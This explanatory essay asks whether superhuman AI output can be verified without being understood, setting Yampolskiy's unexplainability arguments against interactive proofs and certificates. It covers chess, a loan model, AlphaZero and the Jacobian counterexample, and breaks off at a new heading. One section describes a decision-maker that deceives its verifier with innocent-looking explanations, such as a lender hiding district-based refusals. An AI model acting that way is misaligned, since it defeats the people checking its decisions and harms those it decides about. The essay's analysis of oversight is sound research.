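# Checking an AI's answers without understanding them: complexity theory and the argument that superhuman AI cannot be explained

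## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, computer programs and plans that the people receiving them could not have produced, but those people must still decide whether to rely on them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, holds that they would need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, and that they never will if the system is far beyond human ability. A reply comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or randomness a problem takes to solve. Its researchers have shown that a weak party can often verify a much stronger party's work without being able to do that work.

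### Five requests to a chess engine

Suppose a chess program gives up its queen, the most powerful piece on the board, and a person watching can't see why. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses nearly the same example, in which an imagined program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. The person watching might want that demonstration or something quite different.

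| Request | What the person wants | What would meet the request here |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | A better move of one's own | The person's own analysis of the position |
| Check | Grounds for accepting that the move wins | White's answer to every possible defence, each line ending in mate |
| Explain why | The reason the move wins, in terms a player can use again | "Taking the queen pulls the king into the open, where the rooks trap it" |
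| Explain how | An account of how the engine found the move | A record of the positions it searched and the calculations that scored them |
| Vouch for the system | Evidence that the engine will behave well in future | Grounds that cover games it has not yet played |

The check is the easiest of these to make exact. If the sacrifice is the first of the twelve moves, Black replies eleven times before the mate. If Black has two legal replies at every turn, the demonstration has 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 lines of play; with three replies it has 3<sup>11</sup> = 177,147. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow one of these lines, and a short program can run through all of them. Neither task requires skill at the game. But such a demonstration is not always available. Strong engines also sacrifice material for a lasting advantage with no mate in sight, and a full list of defences could then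 be too long to write down.

Someone who had worked through all 177,147 lines might still be unable to say why the sacrifice works. A coach might give a convincing reason in one sentence but overlook a defence, so the reason would not verify that the sacrifice works. A complete log of the engine's arithmetic would show how it found the move but might teach the player nothing about chess. The same gap appears with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an LLM's explanation for an answer can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

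People use the word "explanation" for several of these requests, which causes some of the confusion in the debate. Yampolskiy writes that an explanation is ideally a proof that the decision is correct, and in that sense the list of lines ending in mate is an explanation. In the same paper, he also asks for an account of how billions of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, combined to produce a decision. A system might be able to supply the proof without the account of the weights.

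### The two positions

Yampolskiy argues that people could not understand a fully accurate explanation of some of a superhuman system's decisions, and that any explanation simple enough for them to follow would not be fully accurate. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), he and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt argue that to control such a system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They conclude that people can neither explain nor predict the choices, and so cannot verify anything. They also reject merely probabilistic confidence when the stakes are this high. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy allowed that someone might dismiss any one of these limits on the ground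 that good outcomes are enough, but he replied that the limits add up and together leave people at the mercy of the system. He later told an audience in Seoul that developers must show that a product meets safety guarantees "under all circumstances", according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026).

The reply from complexity theory is that trusting an answer requires some reason to believe it is correct, and that a check can supply that reason with a small fraction of the effort it took to find the answer. In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with a story he learned from his colleague Steven Rudich. A man on a street corner claims that nobody can ever beat him at chess when he plays White. Although there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe, the crowd can test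 his claim by asking him a short series of random questions, each following up the last. His answers will either expose him or make the crowd as confident as it likes that he knows a winning strategy. This method is called an interactive proof, and it rests on a 1990 discovery. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applies the idea to machine learning, using one neural network as the strong but untrustworthy party and another as the limited but trustworthy one. Zhang and colleagues call a similar goal "verifiability without transparency". The user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or a derivation that supports it, without looking inside the model or reconstructing how it generated the answer.

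### The vocabulary of checking

A *prover* supplies an answer together with evidence for it, and does not have to be trusted. The *verifier* is the weaker party that decides whether to accept the answer. When a plumber reports that the leak under the sink has stopped, the plumber is the prover, and the verifier is the householder who runs the tap and feels the pipe for damp but could not have made the repair. In AI safety, the prover is usually an AI system, and the verifier may be a person, a small program or a weaker AI model. The arrangement saves effort because, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prover constructs the whole proof while the verifier examines it one step at a time.

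A *certificate* is evidence, supplied with an answer, that lets the verifier check it quickly. A filled-in sudoku is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. In a standard grid, the verifier checks that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, which means reading 243 entries, and that the grid matches the printed clues. The result doesn't depend on whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied the solution. The list of White's answers to every defence is also a certificate, but it is much longer.

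A *specification* is a precise statement of what an answer or a system must satisfy to count as correct or safe. "A room with two beds, within a mile of the station, for under £100" is a specification because a traveller can test a booking against it, whereas "a pleasant hotel" is too vague to test. If the sudoku verifier left out the condition about the printed clues, it would accept a correct solution to some other puzzle. Likewise, the chess demonstration shows that the queen sacrifice wins, but not that it is the best move, since another move might force mate in five. Zhang and colleagues build the requirement for precision into their model by admitting only statements that have a decidable truth value, so their guarantees do not cover anything vaguer.

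*Completeness* and *soundness* are the two ways in which a checking procedure has to work. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability. Where the procedure involves chance, or a fallible verifier, each property comes with an error rate, written here as δ for completeness and ε for soundness:

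- if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does.

Suppose a woman says she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. A friend tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. They do this twenty times, and the friend believes her only if she gets all twenty right. If she can taste the difference, she always passes, so the test has perfect completeness (δ = 0). If she cannot, she has an even chance of guessing right in each round, so her chance of passing is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. This is the soundness error, and it holds however clever she is, as long as she cannot see the coin or the bottles. The friend can check her claim this way without knowing how taste works.

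Both error rates matter, because lowering one can raise the other. If the woman is a true expert but slips once in a hundred tastings, she gets through all twenty rounds only about 82 per cent of the time, and she would fail a longer test more often. Zhang and colleagues find the same trade-off when a person reviews an LLM's argument. Each extra check helps catch false claims, but it can also lead to a true claim being rejected if the model answers poorly or the reviewer makes a mistake. Computer programs that carry out every check exactly can do much better. For six families of computational tasks, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) reports soundness errors below 2<sup>−23</sup>, about one in eight million, and five of the six have perfect completeness.

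*Polynomial time* is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible amount of work. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time, and doubling the number of digits in both numbers makes roughly four times as much work. Trying every combination on a bicycle lock does not, because each extra dial multiplies the work by ten, so going from three dials to six raises the number of combinations from a thousand to a million. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) starts from the standard definition of an interactive proof, in which the verifier must run in polynomial time and the prover may have unlimited computing power.

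Polynomial time is a rough standard for efficiency. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a procedure taking n<sup>10000</sup> steps would count as efficient and be useless, but defends the convention by arguing that such cases have seldom come up in practice. A computer can also easily compare two long lists or multiply two large tables of numbers, while a tired person may fail at either, so a proof that checking takes polynomial time does not prove that a person can do it.

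### One answer or a whole system

Checking the queen sacrifice tests the claim that one output satisfies the specification for one input, whereas vouching for the engine means claiming that its output will satisfy the specification for every possible input. No number of individual successes proves the general claim. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yampolskiy gives the example of an observer who watches an unknown program for ten minutes and declares it friendly, but has learned nothing about what it will do in the eleventh. The two claims can also differ in whether anyone can prove them. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a proof that no fixed formal verifier can certify every sufficiently complex case of a system obeying its rules, and then recommends certificates for individual cases, which the proof does not rule out.

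A cautious user might therefore stop trying to vouch for the system and instead check each answer, accepting only those that come with a certificate. This policy is hard to fault for a sudoku solver. A verifier that relies on chance needs a lower error rate the more claims it checks, since the cola test, with an error rate of one in a million, would on average let through about one of every million false claims. The policy also covers only claims that are submitted to the verifier and have a specification to check them against. A program could solve sudokus correctly while deleting files, and inspecting the grids would not reveal the deletions.

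This matters in practice because of AI agents, systems that act on their own through other software. Viet Nam News reports that Yampolskiy's examples in Seoul were agents with access to a person's email, passwords and bank account. Actions such as sending a message or moving money may have no agreed specification and no certificate. Results about checking single answers therefore bear on his demand for safety "under all circumstances" only to the extent that a system's behavior consists of answers that somebody checks.

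## What do the arguments that superhuman AI cannot be explained establish?

In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. The first, *unexplainability*, is that for certain decisions the AI cannot give an explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions.

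Both definitions contain the words "certain decisions", so a single decision without an adequate explanation would make the claim true, even if the system could explain every other decision. Yampolskiy grants that simple programs in narrow domains, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are fully explainable, and he places other systems on a spectrum from there to complete opacity. To reach a conclusion about safety, he would also have to show that people's safety depends on some of the unexplained decisions.

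### A loan decision with a hundred causes

Yampolskiy imagines a bank's neural network that reads a hundred facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. The system could report all hundred facts and every weight, but that would be a copy of the model and teach the applicant nothing. It could instead name the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed, and the answer might have been different without them.

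Suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone whose total is above zero. One applicant gets 30 points for her income and 25 for her savings, but loses 0.6 points on each of the other 98 facts, or 58.8 in all. Her total is −3.8, so the bank refuses her. Someone told only about the two largest contributions would have expected approval, so the short explanation fails, as Yampolskiy predicts.

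Now suppose that each of the other 98 facts can lower an applicant's total by at most 0.5 points. Together they can lower it by at most 49, so her 55 points guarantee approval. The explanation "Your income and savings were enough on their own" is then short, comprehensible and true without exception, although it leaves out 98 facts that also affected the total. An explanation can be accurate without being complete, but Yampolskiy's argument treats accuracy and completeness as the same thing. He still has a point about real networks, where such a guarantee may be hard to find and some outcomes may depend on all hundred facts at once.

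Yampolskiy has since acknowledged part of the problem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of the known limits on AI, notes that the 2019 paper leaves open what accuracy is measured against. It then takes the strict view that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. Unexplainability follows almost by definition, because anything shorter is inaccurate and the computation itself is too long to follow. By the same standard, a mechanic who says that a car won't start because the battery is flat has explained it inaccurately, because she left out the chemistry.

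Yampolskiy accepts that people fail the test too. He notes that they cannot explain how they recognize faces, and that patients in split-brain experiments made up reasons for what they had just done. He concludes that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex intelligences. But people rely on surgeons and pilots who could not pass the test, so failing it cannot by itself show that a system is unsafe.

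The survey contains a better argument against short explanations, based on who chooses them. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a decision-maker, an explainer and a verifier who accepts or rejects the decision based on the explanation. Many simplified accounts will fit any one decision, and without the full record the verifier cannot tell which is true. A decision-maker that gains by deceiving the verifier can therefore make harmful decisions that have an innocent explanation, and it will do this better the more it knows about the verifier. A lending system that turned down everyone from one district because they lived there could cite low savings in each case. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the danger is easy to recognize from their examples of courts and politics. It arises when the verifier has to judge an account of how the decision was made. A complete list of chess lines ending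 in mate avoids this problem, because it shows that the sacrifice wins whatever the engine's reasons for playing it.

### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy's most mathematical argument treats explaining as a form of lossless compression, which means rewriting data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. A decision comes from a model and some input data, which can be written together as a single large integer. A useful explanation must be simpler than the full model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Some integers cannot be compressed without loss, so, he argues, some decisions cannot be explained.

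The mathematical fact behind this is easy to prove by counting. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, and a lossless method must give each of them a different compressed version. The number of strings that are at least ten bits shorter is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−10</sup> = 2<sup>n−9</sup> − 1,

which is less than 1/512 of 2<sup>n</sup>. So whatever the method, it can shorten fewer than 1 in 500 strings by ten bits or more. For a saving of twenty bits, the proportion is below 1 in 500,000. Almost every long string is therefore close to incompressible, and no future discovery will change that.

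But the proof counts all strings equally, and the ones people care about are far from typical. A million zeros can be described in three words, a short program can print the first million digits of π, and ordinary software can compress English text because English is repetitive. To apply the theorem to AI, Yampolskiy would need evidence that the relevant information behind important decisions is more like random noise than like English, and he offers none. The counting argument shows that incompressible strings exist, but it leaves open whether the information behind any decision a bank or a hospital needs explained is incompressible.

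A short description may also explain nothing. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess, the training program and a record of the random choices made in training would in principle be enough to regenerate every weight in its network. That description would compress the network without loss, but nobody could learn from it why AlphaZero chooses one move over another. Yampolskiy's own literature review quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author, who write that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, measures "the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them".

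*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) restates the compression argument and states its condition explicitly. It treats understanding a move as breaking it into a chain of steps that are each simple enough for a human mind, and argues that no such chain exists if the strategy is algorithmically irreducible. The paper's main example is move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts first dismissed the move as a mistake, but their surprise is weak evidence of irreducibility, because experts are also surprised by ideas they can follow once somebody has shown them.

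### Gödel's theorem and Charlesworth's

Yampolskiy also draws on a result from mathematical logic, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that for any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions onto conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

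The weak step in the argument is its mapping of decisions to conjectures. For the unprovability of a conjecture to show that the matching decision can't be explained, an explanation of the decision would have to yield a proof of the conjecture. Someone could just as well number the decisions and match the fifth with "5 = 5" and the sixth with "6 = 6", so that every decision corresponded to something provable. Yampolskiy writes that he does not claim the mapping preserves meaning, only that it is a useful tool for showing impossibility in some cases. But unless it preserves meaning, we can't infer anything about the decision from the conjecture.

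Gödel's theorem also does not rule out proving what a computer program decides in a single case. The statement "given this application, this program answers no" has a proof whenever it is true, because one can run the program and write down each step. The proof might be extremely long, but it exists, whereas Gödel's unprovable statements have no proof of any length. The theorem is more likely to affect claims that cover unlimited cases, such as the claim that a program will never take a certain action. Even then, statements that people cannot prove from a set of axioms are also unprovable for a superhuman AI using the same axioms, so the theorem does not describe a gap between the AI and people.

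The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem deals more directly with understanding. Yampolskiy quotes Charlesworth as writing that no artificial or natural agent, including fallible humans, can meet a rigorous, deductive version of the challenge of comprehending itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that "comprehending" a system here means being able to produce correct proofs about it, in a setting that involves predicting whether programs halt. Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself.

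Charlesworth's theorem may be sound, but the inference fails for the explanations most people want. A pocket calculator could print every line of a long division without comprehending anything, and a mathematics teacher can explain a proof without being able to describe what her neurons are doing. The theorem has more force against the idea that a system could give a complete account of how it works. Like Gödel's theorem, it is not specific to superhuman systems. It also sets a high bar for comprehension, since producing proofs about a system is harder than checking proofs that someone else has supplied.

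### Weaker machines, small memories and IQ

The remaining arguments compare the capacities of people and machines. Computer scientists arrange simple models of computation in a hierarchy according to the sets of strings they can recognize. The weakest, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, because its fixed number of states limits how many open brackets it can track. A machine that also has a stack for storing symbols can do this, but it fails at harder tasks that machines higher in the hierarchy can do. Yampolskiy argues that people are to a superintelligence as the weaker machines are to the stronger ones.

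He adds that this is a practical comparison, since a superintelligence would be finite and people, given infinite time, would belong to the same class. That removes most of the support the theorem could give his argument. The proof about brackets depends on strings of unlimited length and a memory that cannot grow, but people can extend their memory by writing things down. The hierarchy also ranks machines by what they can recognize unaided. Complexity theorists have shown that even a finite automaton, if it can toss coins and question a prover, can verify claims it could not decide alone.

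In earlier work on possible minds, which the 2019 paper quotes, Yampolskiy made the related argument that a human mind can never fully understand some minds, because it has a finite number of states and they have far more. But a thirty-digit counter has 10<sup>30</sup> states, and anyone who knows how to add one and carry understands it completely. A large number of states prevents understanding only if no simple rule governs them, which depends on the particular system.

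Yampolskiy also compares human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine memory of a trillion, and suggests that no human could grasp a concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with an average of 100 and, on the usual scale, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, where a normal distribution predicts fewer than one person in 10<sup>23</sup>. Nobody scores 250 because of how the scale is defined, and the scale was never meant to measure the difficulty of ideas, so the threshold carries little information.

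The point about memory is more convincing. A person can work through a long argument one step at a time by writing things down, but some arguments could be too long even for that. If the mate in the earlier chess sacrifice came after thirty replies instead of eleven, with three possible replies for Black at each turn, there would be 3<sup>30</sup> lines of play, about 206 trillion. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take 65 million years. Some of a superhuman system's decisions could quite plausibly have no justification short enough to read in a human lifetime, although nobody has proved this or estimated how common such decisions would be.

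Yampolskiy illustrates the gap with a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets a simplified story or a lie. He thinks the smartest human would be in a worse position asking a superintelligence about some of its decisions. But the five-year-old will probably understand the full answer at fifteen, after some teaching. Researchers can measure how much an adult expert could learn from a machine that is already far ahead, at least in a narrow field, and one group has tried.

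### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that the program used and people did not. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, represented by a direction in the numerical space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. If z<sup>+</sup> stands for the network's activity at a given step along the preferred line and z<sup>−</sup> for its activity at the same step of an inferior one, they searched for the sparsest vector v that satisfies

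v · z<sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup> at every step compared.

Such a vector represents something the good line has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts a good line avoids.

They then used two filters to discard more than 98 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they needed a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of candidates. Students trained on examples of a surviving concept improved more on new examples of it than students trained on random positions. The second filter kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

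Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in three phases: solving puzzles based on the concepts, studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and attempting new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

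| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move matters because, in the line AlphaZero calculated, White later sacrifices the queen, and the sacrifice works only if that pawn has moved and left Black's king exposed. Without the pawn move, White would be lost. One player called AlphaZero's ideas in such positions useful but "not natural".

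This is evidence that experts can learn from a machine that plays far better than they do, but it comes from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They warn that the second set of puzzles might have been easier, or that the study phase might have primed the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to separate these possibilities. The abstract of the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment cannot show this, because the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. The 97.6 per cent figure does not measure what lies beyond human grasp either, since a candidate could have dropped out because earlier versions of the program already played those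 positions well.

The grandmasters learned by example to find more of AlphaZero's moves, which is closer to learning a skill than to receiving an account of how the network works. The researchers admit that their verbal descriptions may not capture the concepts and that it is unclear exactly what the positions for one concept have in common. So the players learned something useful without anyone producing the fully accurate and comprehensible explanation that Yampolskiy demands.

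Other work suggests that a machine's concepts need not be wholly foreign to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although it had never seen a human game. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses research that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal parts. It proposes a "no alien concepts" conjecture, which holds that nothing important to the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems is fundamentally incomprehensible to people. This conjecture is as unproven as Yampolskiy's claims, and both may be guesses about systems that do not yet exist. The chess results give the conjecture a little support, but they come from a game with clear rules that people have studied for centuries.

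### What Yampolskiy's own survey counts as proven

The 2019 abstract calls unexplainability and incomprehensibility "impossibility results". Brcic and Yampolskiy are more cautious. Their survey includes a table of dozens of limits, with a "Proven" column that marks each one as yes, no, or argued without rigor. Unexplainability is marked no, and so is incomprehensibility as the 2019 paper argues for it. Charlesworth's theorem, also listed under incomprehensibility, is marked yes. Beside each no, Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the argument treats an explanation as a proof, relies on limits from logic or on the length of proofs, and assumes either an honest system or access to the full model. For both results, the table lists the mechanism behind the limit as "deduction" and the kind of system affected as "data".

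In their conclusion, Brcic and Yampolskiy say they divided the results into proven theorems and conjectures, which puts Yampolskiy's two claims among the conjectures. They also write that the limits of deduction and our ignorance of the physical world's basic laws rule out 100 per cent guarantees of safety. They consider probabilistic guarantees attainable and ask how much is enough.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that the best we can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI", and that this is not enough when the risk is human extinction. Yampolskiy (2024), in *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, a book for a wider audience, devotes a chapter to the two claims and the next to unverifiability. In his 2026 talk in Seoul, he repeated that real control would require people to explain a system and predict its actions.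 Viet Nam News quotes him as saying "We don't have that capability", and reports his view that larger models are making the task harder. This is a claim about the current state of research, which better research could overturn, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that no explanation could ever exist.

### The price of explainable decisions

If some decisions cannot be explained, a developer could build a system that makes only explainable ones. Yampolskiy considered this idea in 2019 and rejected it in a couple of sentences. He wrote that such a system would not be making the best decision for the problem, and that people should discourage this restriction because it might have consequences for safety.

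The restriction may cost nothing. A chess player who can choose between a mate that anyone can verify and a mysterious move with a slightly higher evaluation gives up nothing by taking the mate, since a win is a win. In medicine or engineering the cost could be real. Suppose that a system's best explainable option is worth 90 units of benefit and its best unexplained option is worth 100, but that the unexplained option has a probability p of being harmful and causing a loss of L. Its expected value is then 100(1 − p) − pL, and the explainable option is better whenever

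p > 10 / (100 + L).

If the possible loss is 900 units, the restriction is worthwhile once the risk of harm exceeds 1 per cent. If the loss is about a million units, a risk of 1 in 100,000 is enough. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more performance it makes sense to give up. Yampolskiy believes that the possible catastrophe is as large as any can be, which counts against his objection.

He reasons this way elsewhere. In the 2022 paper he describes a balance in which people sacrifice some of a system's capability for some control, and says that such a system could still be very beneficial and present only a limited risk. In Seoul he recommended narrow tools for specific problems over general superintelligence, which is a much larger sacrifice than choosing the second-best explainable option. But the restriction helps only if the explanations screen out harmful decisions, which a persuasive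 story would not do. It also fails in an emergency if the only explainable options are bad or the explanation takes too long to check.

### Proof, understanding and checking

Two remarks in Yampolskiy's 2019 paper are more favorable to the reply from complexity theory than he seems to intend. First, he equates an ideal explanation with a proof of correctness. If that is right, a person who has checked such a proof already has what an ideal explanation provides. Second, according to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the 2019 paper vaguely defines understanding as proof-checking. Under that definition, to say that an AI is incomprehensible is to say that some proofs are too long or too difficult for a person to check.

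An unaided person very likely could not understand every explanation a superhuman AI gives, since the one for chess runs to 206 trillion lines. But a computer that examined a billion lines a second could check them all in under three days. The person would then be trusting a simple checking program instead of the chess engine. Yampolskiy objects that the checking program needs its own verifier, but that is a different objection from saying that nobody could understand the engine's explanation.

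Yampolskiy's other remark is that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it. He immediately adds that both could be beyond the smartest human, and since he gives no estimate of the difference, he may be right. But following a line of the chess demonstration takes less intelligence than either, since it requires only the rules of the game. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* also distinguishes checking from understanding, and describes people facing a far stronger system as able to check that it succeeded but not to know how. Its example, Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo, is a weak form of checking because it confirmed AlphaGo's strategy only after the game was over. A decision that could do irreversible harm would have to be checked before it was carried out.

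Yampolskiy's 2019 paper ends by warning that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation would be unable to tell if it began giving wrong or manipulative ones. This is a serious danger when an answer comes with nothing to check. If it comes with a proof, a checker can catch a wrong answer even if nobody understands the system. But his point about repairs still applies, because an engineer learns from a rejected proof that the system failed, but almost nothing about why.

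## When is an answer easier to check than to find?

In July 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system settled a question that other mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. His answer is a formula three lines long, and anyone who can multiply out brackets can check it. Few answers are so much easier to check than to find, and some claims have no known easy check.

### A map that nothing can undo

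A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With three numbers, it moves each point (x, y, z) of space to another point. The map's *Jacobian determinant* is a formula, built from its derivatives, for how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map has an inverse for nearby points. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first one completely. In other words, a map that is invertible near every point would have to be invertible as a whole (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). With one variable, this is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose slope is the same nonzero number everywhere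 is a straight line. For example, (x − 6)/2 undoes 2x + 6.

The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2026) traces the statement to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, who presented it as a theorem. According to MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture*, Kraus's proof was flawed and covered only two dimensions, and journals and books have carried at least five incorrect proofs. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* lists the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose arguments contained subtle errors.

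On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture is false. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after a friend, the mathematician Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). His post contained a map with these three outputs:

- first: (1 + xy)<sup>3</sup>z + y<sup>2</sup>(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
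- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, the map would have an inverse. But the map sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to the same point, (0, 2, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse could send (0, 2, 0) back to only one of them.

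The point (1, −1, 5) is the easiest to check. Here xy = −1, so 1 + xy = 0 and 4 + 3xy = 1, and the outputs are:

- first: 0<sup>3</sup> × 5 + (−1)<sup>2</sup> × 0 × 1 = 0
- second: −1 + 3 × 1 × 0<sup>2</sup> × 5 + 3 × 1 × (−1)<sup>2</sup> × 1 = −1 + 0 + 3 = 2
- third: 2 × 1 − 3 × 1<sup>2</sup> × (−1) − 1<sup>3</sup> × 5 = 2 + 3 − 5 = 0

The determinant needs a different kind of check, because nobody could test infinitely many points one by one. Algebra deals with them all together. Let u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x<sup>2</sup>z. Wherever x is not zero, the three outputs are equal to

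(u + u<sup>2</sup> − gu<sup>3</sup>)/x<sup>2</sup>, (2 + 4u − 3gu<sup>2</sup>)/x and gx.

When one map follows another, their determinants multiply. The step from (x, y, z) to (x, u, g) has determinant −x<sup>3</sup>. The step from (x, u, g) to the outputs has determinant 2/x<sup>3</sup>, because every term containing u or g cancels. The product is −2. The full map's determinant is also −2 where x is zero, because it is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

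Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. Earlier theorems had narrowed the search only a little, ruling out counterexamples of degree two or less and those in two variables up to degree 100 (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). The two-variable question is still open.

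People could check the map without knowing how it had been found. Monash Lens reported that the details of Alpöge's prompts and the model's output were not yet public. Even so, someone had checked the result in Lean by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, he told Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Lean is a proof checker, a program that mechanically tests every step of a formally written proof. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in another proof checker, Isabelle, and extended the result to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

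Explaining why the counterexample works took a little longer. Mathew told Roytburg that people could see that the result was correct, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Gao credits the geometric explanation to a mathematician named Speyer, who published it on July 23. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. The map uses a more complicated curve that has three tangent lines through a typical point, and each line gives a different starting point with the same destination. Finding counterexamples also became easier, while the arithmetic for checking Alpöge's three points stayed the same. Gao dates an infinite family of counterexamples to the day after the announcement, and by September van den Essen (2026) had presented a simpler method in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

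### NP: when a yes answer has a short certificate

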